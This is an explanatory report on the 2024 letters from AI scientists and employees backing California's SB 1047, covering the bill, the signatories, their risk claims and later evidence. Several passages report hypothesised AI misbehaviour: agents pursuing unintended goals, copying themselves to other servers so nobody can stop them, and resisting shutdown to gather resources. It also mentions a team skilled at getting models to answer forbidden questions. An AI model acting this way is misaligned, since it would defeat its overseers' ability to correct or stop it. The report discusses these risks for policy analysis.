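# The 2024 letters from AI scientists in support of California's SB 1047

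## Which letters did AI scientists send, and what was the bill?

On 7 August 2024, professors Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell wrote to California's leaders in support of Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a proposed law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. They addressed the letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Senate President pro Tempore Mike McGuire and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They warned of catastrophic harm from the next generation of AI and asked the legislators to leave the bill's basic measures in place.

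Three more appeals followed this August letter within five weeks. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, published their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) in late August. In early September Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. On 9 September current and former staff of the leading AI companies issued a statement, which Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The signatories had asked a state to impose legal duties on companies, based in large part on scientists' judgment, to prevent harms that no AI model had yet caused.

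### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill's full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The industry uses "frontier" to describe the most capable models of the day. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The amount of arithmetic used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

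SB 1047 applied to "covered models", mainly those whose training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent heavily on fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), under lower compute and cost thresholds. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would qualify.

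Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", and the definition set a high bar. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text as both houses finally passed it, lists four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime;
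- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. The bill did not cover most of what people complain about in AI, such as biased decisions or the copying of artists' work.

Before training began, the bill required the developer to secure the model against theft and misuse and to write a safety and security protocol. This plan set out how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, what safeguards it would use and under what conditions it would switch the model off. The developer had to publish the plan with trade secrets and dangerous details redacted, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. Before putting the model to commercial or public use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or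 materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

The developer would have further duties for as long as people used the model. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The term covered a model acting on its own initiative, the theft or escape of its weights, and the failure of important controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

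The shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", caused more confusion than any other. The bill required developers to be able to stop the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy under their control. The limit to copies under their control matters for open-weight models, because developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, and cannot recall the copies people have saved. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had earlier amended it so that developers did not have to shut down copies they no longer controlled, as TIME reported when it published the August letter.

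Much of SB 1047 depended on "reasonable care", an old standard in American law. Under this standard, a person who takes fewer precautions than a prudent person would in the same position is negligent and may have to pay for the resulting harm. Strict liability, which the bill did not use, is harsher because a defendant pays even after taking every sensible precaution. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether staff had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors would settle the matter alone.

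The scientists and the former OpenAI staff both singled out the bill's whistleblower protections for praise. Under the bill, a developer could not stop an employee from going to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, or punish one who did, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the new law. The same protection applied if the employee reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be a covered one and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees. Companies also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it a monthly update. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google, which opposed the bill, had said little about these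 provisions in their lengthy letters to lawmakers.

The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could sue for damages, a court order or civil penalties. The largest penalties applied to violations that caused death, injury or loss of property, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeated violation, in addition to damages. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the thresholds from 2027, and operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which depended on later funding.

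SB 1047 applied to all developers doing business in California, as Bengio and colleagues wrote, wherever those developers were based. The final text's definition of a developer has no residence requirement. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* wrongly said that the bill covered only developers based in the state.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to the legislation database AGORA's entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A California bill's author must be a legislator, but the bill may also have sponsors, which are outside organisations that propose it and campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group.

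| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 2 April | The Senate Judiciary Committee holds its hearing |
| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| 5 June to 3 July | Legislators amend the text three times |
| 7 August | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell send the August letter |
| 15 August | Wiener makes substantial concessions; new versions of the text follow on 19 and 22 August |
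| 22 or 23 August | Saunders and Kokotajlo send their letter |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 (49–15 in the first announcement) |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the amended text, 30–9 |
| Early September | Academics publish their letter |
| 9 September | The bill reaches Newsom's desk; AI company staff publish the employees' statement |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill, a day before his deadline |

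The August letter came before Wiener's concessions of mid-August, and the other three letters came after them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that in spring the bill provided for a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. In August Wiener dropped this body, the Frontier Model Division, and kept only the board. He also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance", the standard that developers had found most alarming, with "reasonable care". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the changes to the week of 19 August.

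The four professors called SB 1047 light-touch when it was somewhat stricter than the version Newsom vetoed. They also wrote that it would be "a historic mistake to strike out the basic measures of this bill". Eight days later, the bill's author removed a good deal of it but kept the safety protocol, the testing and the whistleblower protections. All four professors signed the academics' letter in September, which suggests that they thought the basic measures were still there.

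Sources differ by one vote on the Assembly result. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15 on the day of the vote, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Later accounts give 48–16, and the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 names in favour. Both results add up to 64 votes, so one member probably switched from yes to no after the press release went out. The bill passed either way, and 48–16 is the better figure to use.

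### The letters and the people who signed them

The August letter had few signatories, and its influence depended on who they were. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who had also worked at Google, specialise in neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Newspapers often call them "godfathers of AI", a title they share with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who opposed the bill. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which, according to TIME, is widely considered the field's standard textbook.

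Lessig, unlike the other three signatories, has no technical record in AI. He teaches law at Harvard, founded Creative Commons, whose licences let authors share their work freely, and made his name with books on copyright and the regulation of the internet. Bengio and colleagues introduced themselves as "senior artificial intelligence technical and policy researchers", which covers all four, but later wrote as "some of the experts who understand these systems most", which fits only three. But a good part of the letter is about law. Its claims about licensing, strict liability and the powers of federal agencies fall within Lessig's field, where the three computer scientists had no special authority.

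Unlike the professors, Saunders and Kokotajlo had experience inside a company that was fighting the bill. Saunders had been a member of OpenAI's technical staff and Kokotajlo of its policy staff. They wrote to the same three politicians in response to OpenAI's public opposition to SB 1047. The copy of their letter on the technology site The Decoder is dated 22 August, while the copy published by the campaign for the bill, titled *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), is dated 23 August. A day's delay in posting would explain the difference.

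Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they had resigned because they lost trust in OpenAI to develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They said the company had released its GPT-4 model in India in violation of its own safety procedures, suffered a major security breach despite claims of strict controls, and fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also wrote that OpenAI had made departing staff sign away the right to criticise it or lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. Tech.co, drawing on reporting by Vox, gave the same account of the exit agreements and added that OpenAI backed away from them after a public outcry.

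Saunders and Kokotajlo spent most of the rest of their letter rebutting OpenAI's case against the bill. Their central argument concerned the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. If OpenAI had already promised most of what SB 1047 required, they argued, it must be objecting to having to prove that it kept the promise. They contrasted OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. The inference about OpenAI is fair but incomplete, because a company can also object to the courts and penalties that come with a legal duty, a possibility they did not address. They had also left OpenAI in protest, so they were not neutral witnesses. Their evidence is strongest where others could check it, as with the exit agreements.

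The largest group of researchers signed the academics' letter, and its text is correspondingly cautious. The signatories told Newsom that they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address" but agreed that he should sign it. The letter is undated, but Axios, writing on Monday 9 September, placed it in the previous week, which was after the final votes.

The academics' letter has 81 signatories. Going by the titles they gave, 37 (46 percent) are doctoral students, 29 are professors of some rank, 8 are other researchers, fellows or directors of research centres, and 7 hold postdoctoral posts. Of the 29 professors, 15 name a post in computer science, AI, machine learning or a closely related field such as statistics or electrical engineering. Five teach law, and the others include a physicist, a mathematician and a philosopher.

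The list also leans towards Berkeley, Russell's university. Twenty-eight of the 81 signatories, more than a third, gave a current position or place of study there. The signatures still have value, since a doctoral student in machine learning may know the current models better than an emeritus professor, but "academics" describes the group more accurately than "leading scientists". The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also chose a modest description, claiming "over 70 academic researchers" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). That figure may be an earlier total, since the page with the letter invited further signatures through a form.

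The published totals for the employees' statement also vary. Tech.co counted 113 signatories, Axios wrote of "around 120", and by the end of September the sponsors were citing "120+ employees at frontier AI companies". Axios was plainly rounding, and the sponsors' figure came almost three weeks later, when more people may have signed. Counts could also differ because some signatories were anonymous. The sponsors' wording is less accurate than their number, because many of the signatories were no longer employees. Hinton had left Google, and Saunders, Kokotajlo and Jan Leike had left OpenAI, where Leike had co-led the team responsible for controlling AI systems more capable than humans.

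The signatories still in their jobs included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI. Neither was defying his employer, since Musk supported the bill and Anthropic had come to view it favourably. But 37 of the 113 signatories, about a third, put themselves at odds with their employers by signing. The San Francisco Standard, whose figures Tech.co repeated, found that they worked for companies that opposed SB 1047: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. In the short statement, the signatories wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", that companies could feasibly test for these risks, and that the bill was a meaningful step forward.

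| Letter | Date (2024) | Addressee | Signatories | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August letter | 7 August | Newsom, McGuire and Rivas | 4 professors, three of computer science and one of law | To win passage and keep the bill's basic measures intact |
| Saunders and Kokotajlo | 22 or 23 August | Newsom, McGuire and Rivas | 2 former OpenAI employees | To answer OpenAI's opposition and argue for whistleblower protection |
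| Academics' letter | Early September, undated | Newsom | 81 academics, of whom 29 professors and 37 doctoral students | To ask Newsom to sign |
| Employees' statement | 9 September | Public statement, with the bill before Newsom | 113 to about 120 current and former AI company staff, some anonymous | To show support for the bill inside the industry |

Adding the rows of this table would overstate the number of people who signed, because several signed more than one document. All four people who wrote the August letter also signed the academics' letter. Hinton, Saunders and Kokotajlo also signed the employees' statement. If that statement had 113 signatories, at most 193 different people signed the four documents.

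## What did the scientists claim about catastrophic risk?

The signatories of the four documents all supported SB 1047, but they made different claims about the danger of AI. The four professors who wrote the August letter gave the fullest argument and sounded the most confident, while the 81 academics claimed much less. Neither group presented any data, so legislators who wanted to check their claims had to rely on other research, which was limited and had found little sign of catastrophic danger in the models of the time.

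### The argument of the August letter

Bengio and colleagues made their case about risk in two short paragraphs. It has five steps:

1. As AI advances, there is a growing risk that people could misuse it to attack critical infrastructure, develop dangerous weapons or cause catastrophic harm in some other way.
2. Two trends add to this risk. Companies are building autonomous agents, which are AI systems that take significant actions without human direction, and AI is overtaking humans in more and more fields.
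3. The exact nature and timing of the risks are uncertain, but the risks are "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary.
4. Without such precautions, there is a "real possibility" that some of the risks could emerge within years rather than decades.
5. The state should therefore keep the basic measures of the bill.

The professors stated as fact that the risks were growing and that companies were working on agents. They were confident that the risks justified testing, but said only that catastrophic risks might arrive early.

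The harms in this argument closely follow the bill's definition of critical harm. The main difference is that the bill treats autonomy as a separate source of harm, while the professors described it as making the other dangers worse.

The four professors did not mention human extinction or a loss of human control over AI in their August letter, although three of them had recently warned of both. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 22 colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that unchecked AI development could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". The journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The professors probably left extinction out of the letter because a legislator could vote for the bill's safety tests out of concern about cyberattacks alone, without believing that AI might cause extinction.

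The *Science* article also explains why agents should add to the danger, which the professors' letter did not. Developers train an AI system by rewarding the behaviour they want. The reward usually fails to capture their whole intention, so the system may learn to earn it in a way they did not foresee. It may also pursue the wrong goal in situations that its training data did not cover. A chatbot with such a flaw gives a bad answer, but an agent could acquire money, win people's trust or copy itself to other servers so that nobody could stop it. Bengio and colleagues added that companies might let AI systems make important decisions anyway and stop paying people to check them, because competitors would do the same.

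It would be easy to misread the phrase "probable and significant enough". The professors did not claim that a catastrophe was more likely than not. They claimed that its probability and its size together were high enough to justify precautions. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without a given precaution, r the share of that probability that the precaution removes, L the loss and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth its cost if

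p × r × L > C

Suppose a set of safety tests costs $5 million and would halve the chance of a $500 million loss, the bill's threshold for damage. The tests are worthwhile if the chance of that loss without them is above 2 percent. For a $50 billion loss, the chance only needs to be above 0.02 percent.

So the professors could be right about testing even if a catastrophe was quite unlikely. But they didn't estimate any of these quantities and offered their expertise instead. Readers can't tell from the letter whether they were thinking of a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance, or whether all four had the same figure in mind.

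Their claim about timing is weaker still. They wrote that "some" of the risks "could" emerge within years, and only if nobody took appropriate precautions. A risk also emerges before any disaster, as soon as someone builds a model that could do the damage. Bengio had earlier spoken more bluntly, saying that humans could lose control to rogue AI systems in "as little as a few years", according to *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk. The only claim in the August letter with a firm deadline was the professors' prediction that the release of the next generation of models within a year would make it more evident that weakening the bill was a mistake.

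### Why a longer list of names came with a weaker claim

In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, the signatories wrote only that there was "a chance" of increasingly dangerous systems in the next few years. They called the risk of mass harm from future AI "real", which does not imply that the risk is large. They openly disagreed about how fast AI would progress and which risks were most worrying. They also worried that AI systems would damage the economy if no one were accountable for the harm they caused, a concern the August letter does not discuss.

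The most likely explanation for the weaker claim is that everyone who signs a joint letter has to accept all of it. If each signatory has a private estimate of the risk, the group can only sign a figure as high as its least worried member's estimate, and adding signatories can only lower that limit. Three of the four August signatories had written the *Science* article together, so they knew that they largely agreed. The academics' letter had to suit 81 people, among them law professors and doctoral students in civil engineering and business administration. Many of them could support the bill's rules on responsibility without any firm view on when AI might help someone build a weapon.

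The number of names only partly explains how strong the claims were, because the *Science* article had 25 authors and made stronger claims than either letter. Its authors wrote a consensus paper together, whereas the academics' letter was open to new signatures from people who had no part in writing it. People who draft an open letter have to choose between strong wording and a long, varied list of names.

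The change of wording is not evidence that Hinton or Bengio had become less worried by September. The four professors could sign both letters without changing their minds, because someone who thinks a risk is probable enough to require testing can also agree that there is a chance of it. Unlike the August letter, which gives only their view, the September letter gives the minimum that a much larger group would accept.

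The current and former AI company staff made claims closer to those of the four professors. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote of "foreseeable risks of catastrophic harm" from developing frontier models without adequate precautions. They cited the *Science* article and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". They also conceded that nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. The employees' statement, which Axios quoted, gave cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons as examples of severe risks that might come soon.

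All four groups were mainly worried about future models, so their claims are hard to test against the evidence of 2024, when researchers could run experiments only on existing models.

### What the evidence showed in mid-2024

The *Science* article, a consensus paper with no new experiments, was the most prominent scientific publication on the signatories' side. Its best data concern the speed of progress. Bengio and colleagues reported that each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If these trends multiply, the effective resources behind the leading models were growing about tenfold a year. This supports the claim that the next generation would be much more capable.

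"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" offers much less evidence that more capable models would be catastrophic. It notes that developers quickly adapted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments. But it acknowledges that researchers disagree about how extreme risks would arise, and that nobody knows how long the missing capabilities will take to develop. It says we must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical fields "within the current decade or the next". That period runs to the late 2030s, which makes it a looser forecast than the August letter's "within years".

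They argued for acting early because the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". This restates the inequality above in words, again without numbers. A critic could accept everything in the article about the pace of progress and still reject this judgement, for example because premature rules might delay useful products for years.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, by a group of 75 experts chaired by Bengio (2024), was the most thorough review of the evidence. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel, and Russell was a senior adviser. The interim version appeared in May 2024, about three months before the August letter, and its claims about each danger the professors named are far more cautious than the letter's.

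The experts found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. Existing models could solve basic exercises and hack a highly insecure website, but they failed at multi-step tasks that required longer planning. The few available studies on biological weapons did not clearly show that AI helped an attacker more than the internet did. The experts did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons because there was too little research. They added that future large-scale threats were hard to rule out.

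They broadly agreed that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because agents could still do very little. They disagreed about future systems. Some thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. Mathematical models suggested that many goal-directed agents would resist being switched off and try to gather resources. But most of these models assumed a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals.

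Bengio's group warned that on this question "the opinions of scientists cannot replace this research", but the August letter relies on such opinions. That does not make the letter inconsistent with the interim report, which was a joint product and did not claim to represent its chair's own views. The experts had also deliberately left policymakers to decide how much caution an uncertain risk deserves. In August Bengio and Russell gave their own answer, which was a reasonable policy judgement but not the only one compatible with the state of the science.

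Two experiments had directly tested whether AI could help someone plan or prepare a biological attack. Researchers call such help "uplift", the improvement over what the same person could do with the internet alone.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers. Each team wrote a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios, such as that of a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person.

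Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores in a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, so that a well-planned operation could not make up for unworkable biology. One team scored 4.50 for its operation and 1.25 for its biology, which gave it a final score of 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

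Plans from teams with a language model scored slightly worse on average than plans from teams without one (3.30 versus 3.52), but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 64 percent of such experiments (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7.

With only twelve teams, however, the experiment could not rule out a moderate effect. The published scores give a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than the model. The highest score, 5.24, went to an additional team skilled at getting models to answer forbidden questions, although fewer experts scored its plan. Mouton and colleagues attributed the quality of the plan's biology to careful reading of published papers.

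OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger experiment. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. It randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 in addition to the internet. The experts given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Every participant worked on five tasks covering the stages from the first idea for a biological threat to its release. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

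| Comparison | Measure | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 teams with a language model, 4 without | Viability of attack plan (1–9) | −0.22 |
| 25 experts with GPT-4, 25 without | Accuracy of answers (1–10) | +0.88 |
| 25 experts with GPT-4, 25 without | Completeness of answers (1–10) | +0.82 |
| 25 students with GPT-4, 25 without | Accuracy of answers (1–10) | +0.25 |
| 25 students with GPT-4, 25 without | Completeness of answers (1–10) | +0.41 |

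OpenAI called its result "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. This conclusion depended on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold for significance by the number of comparisons, because researchers who make many comparisons will find some large differences by luck. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Walsh (2024), writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that critics objected mainly to this correction. They had a point, because the correction guards against false alarms, but in a safety test a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm, as OpenAI itself pointed out.

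Both experiments measured planning and access to information, and neither involved laboratory work, which limits what they can show. Information may not be the main obstacle for attackers. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods for making biological threats were already easy to find online, yet such attacks are very rare. Mouton and colleagues cited a database with 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.02 percent. If attackers mostly lack practical skill, a chatbot that summarises published papers adds little danger, but a model that could guide a beginner through laboratory work might add a great deal. In mid-2024, no study had tested whether a model could do this.

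The evidence at the time therefore supported the signatories' weaker claims better than their stronger ones. It showed rapid progress and could not rule out serious danger from the next models, roughly as the academics wrote, but it did not show that any model had significantly helped an attacker. The experiments used 2023 models, all below SB 1047's thresholds, and their results do not carry over to the much more capable models that followed.

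### The "science fiction" dilemma

Bengio and colleagues also argued that companies should accept the bill whether or not the risks were real, an argument that seemed to need no evidence about probability. Some AI investors had dismissed the bill as a response to "science fiction scenarios". The professors replied that if the risks were science fiction, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them", and that if the risks were real, it would be irresponsible to be underprepared.

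The scientists were right about damages. A developer would owe none if it had taken reasonable care, or if its models had never contributed to a critical harm. A company that is certain its models can never contribute to mass casualties should therefore expect to pay nothing under this rule and lose nothing by accepting it.

The leading developers had also treated the risks as real. OpenAI opposed the bill, but it had paid for the largest experiment on biological uplift. At the Seoul summit, AI developers had promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* reminded Newsom that they had also promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

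But damages were only part of what the bill would have cost a company. Its expected cost has three parts:

expected cost = C + p × D + q × E

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the company will owe damages for a real catastrophe, D is the amount of those damages, q is the probability that the state or a court will act against the company by mistake, and E is the cost of such a mistake. If the risks are science fiction, p is zero and the company can expect to owe no damages. The cost of complying and the expected cost of mistaken action remain, and the professors mentioned neither in their reply to the investors.

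A company would have had to pay for the safety protocol, the tests and the yearly audit whether or not the danger existed. Anthropic called this "a feasible compliance burden", according to the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, but a company that believed the risks were imaginary would still have considered the expense a waste.

Legal uncertainty added to this cost. When the professors wrote, the bill still required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (Pillay and Booth, 2024). This was hard to do with the science of the time. Bengio's own expert group had concluded in May that no existing assessment method could provide strong assurances against most harms from AI. A developer could have run every available test, found nothing and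 still not known whether a court would be satisfied. The later change to "reasonable care" reduced this uncertainty but did not remove it, because no court had yet decided what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

Officials could have enforced the bill mistakenly for two reasons. First, a developer could have been penalized for creating an imminent threat to public safety even if no one had been hurt, and officials can misjudge a threat. Second, cyberattacks and epidemics also happen without AI. After a real disaster, a developer might have had to defend itself against the claim that its model had materially enabled the attack, even if the attacker could have managed without it. The bill's exclusion of information available elsewhere would have helped, but the developer would have had to argue the point in court.

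The dilemma also leaves out critics who took the risks seriously but disliked the bill for other reasons. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of opponents objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Someone who believes that AI will help terrorists can still think the law should target the terrorists. Not all the critics were investors. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, sent Wiener a letter about the bill on the same day as the four professors (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener disputed several of her claims four days later in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

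The other half of the dilemma, that it would be irresponsible to be underprepared for a real risk, is true of every hazard from asteroids to bank failures. To decide how much preparation to require, a legislator still needs estimates of how likely the harm is and what the precautions cost, which the professors had left out.

Bengio and colleagues' reply works best against a developer who denies the danger and objects only to paying damages. To answer a critic who objected to the cost of compliance, they needed to show that this cost was small, and they had the material to do so. If a model cost $100 million to train, the bill's main threshold, spending $5 million on compliance would have added only 5 percent, and less for a developer who already planned to do much of the testing. They mentioned the threshold and the voluntary commitments, but used them to answer a different objection, that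 the bill would drive startups out of California.

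## Have the letters' predictions held up?

In the August letter, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell made two testable predictions. They wrote that removing the basic measures of SB 1047 would be a mistake that would become "even more evident within a year", when developers released more capable systems. They also saw a real possibility that some catastrophic risks would emerge within years rather than decades. Developers did release more capable systems within a year, but people still dispute whether losing the bill's measures was a mistake. The second prediction looks stronger than it did in 2024, mainly because AI models have become much better at hacking, although no catastrophe has happened.

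### What would count as evidence

In their one-year prediction, Bengio and colleagues forecast that a more capable generation of models would arrive by August 2025 and make the danger plainer. Their policy judgement was that it would then look like a mistake for California to have gone without the bill's basic measures. They were warning legislators not to cut parts of the bill, but the warning fairly applies to Newsom's veto too, since he rejected the whole bill.

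A stall in AI progress would have refuted the forecast. The judgement is harder to test. A disaster that the bill would have prevented would support it, as would proof that companies were skipping precautions the bill required. Companies taking the same precautions without a law would count against the judgement.

People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about the bill. In his veto message, which the California State Assembly quoted in its analysis of a later AI bill, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that SB 1047 did not rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. For him, stronger evidence of danger was a reason to regulate, but not necessarily through this bill.

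The professors hedged their prediction about timing so heavily that almost nothing could refute it soon. If "within years" means less than ten years, the prediction runs until 2034. A disaster would confirm it, and a model that could clearly help someone cause one would support it. The best evidence against it would be a long stall in AI development, or good experiments in which capable models gave attackers no useful help.

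### The year to August 2025

The letters' forecast about AI came true. After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on powerful models. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by their working group, said that models had improved rapidly since the veto. New models could reason through a problem in many steps, and agents could run simple errands online, such as ordering groceries, with little supervision.

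The developers' own safety assessments also became more worrying over the year:

| Date (2025) | Developer and model | Developer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI, deep research | "Medium" risk for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomy |
| February | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No need for stronger safeguards, but a "substantial probability" that the next model would need them |
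| Spring | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Past the early-warning level for significant help with major cyberattacks |
| April | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | "On the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats |
| May | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards applied as a precaution |
| July | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
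| August | OpenAI, GPT-5 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, exactly a year after the date of the August letter.

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Its previous model had not needed them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The safeguards included filters that checked questions and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. But Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 required the safeguards.

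OpenAI was equally unsure. Its "High" rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave this rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, but said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level. It wrote the same about GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought that releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

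Neither company claimed to have built a model that could help a beginner make a weapon, but neither could rule it out any longer. That was a real change from OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4, which OpenAI said showed a mild uplift at most. The new ratings were probably more than companies exaggerating the power of their products, because the safeguards used computing power and, as Anthropic acknowledged, sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

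Bommasani and colleagues also concluded that the evidence of danger had grown, even in the three months between their draft and their final text. They were not fully independent of the signatories, because they relied heavily on the expert review that Bengio chaired, and Bengio and Lessig both reviewed their draft. They listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence". Experts still disagreed widely about these risks, with some thinking they were decades away and others believing that harm to a whole society could come within months.

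The same reports are weaker evidence for the professors' judgement about the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models for dangerous abilities and added safeguards, as SB 1047 would have required, even though no such law was in force. An opponent of the bill could conclude that it was unnecessary, but a supporter could answer that both companies had set their own thresholds and could change them, and that no law required a less careful competitor to take the same precautions.

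A development that year also exposed a weakness in the bill. Bommasani and colleagues noted that developers needed less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance, and cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model with dangerous abilities could fall below SB 1047's thresholds if such models became cheap enough to train. Officials could have lowered the computing power threshold, but not the $100 million minimum for training cost, which was set in the bill itself.

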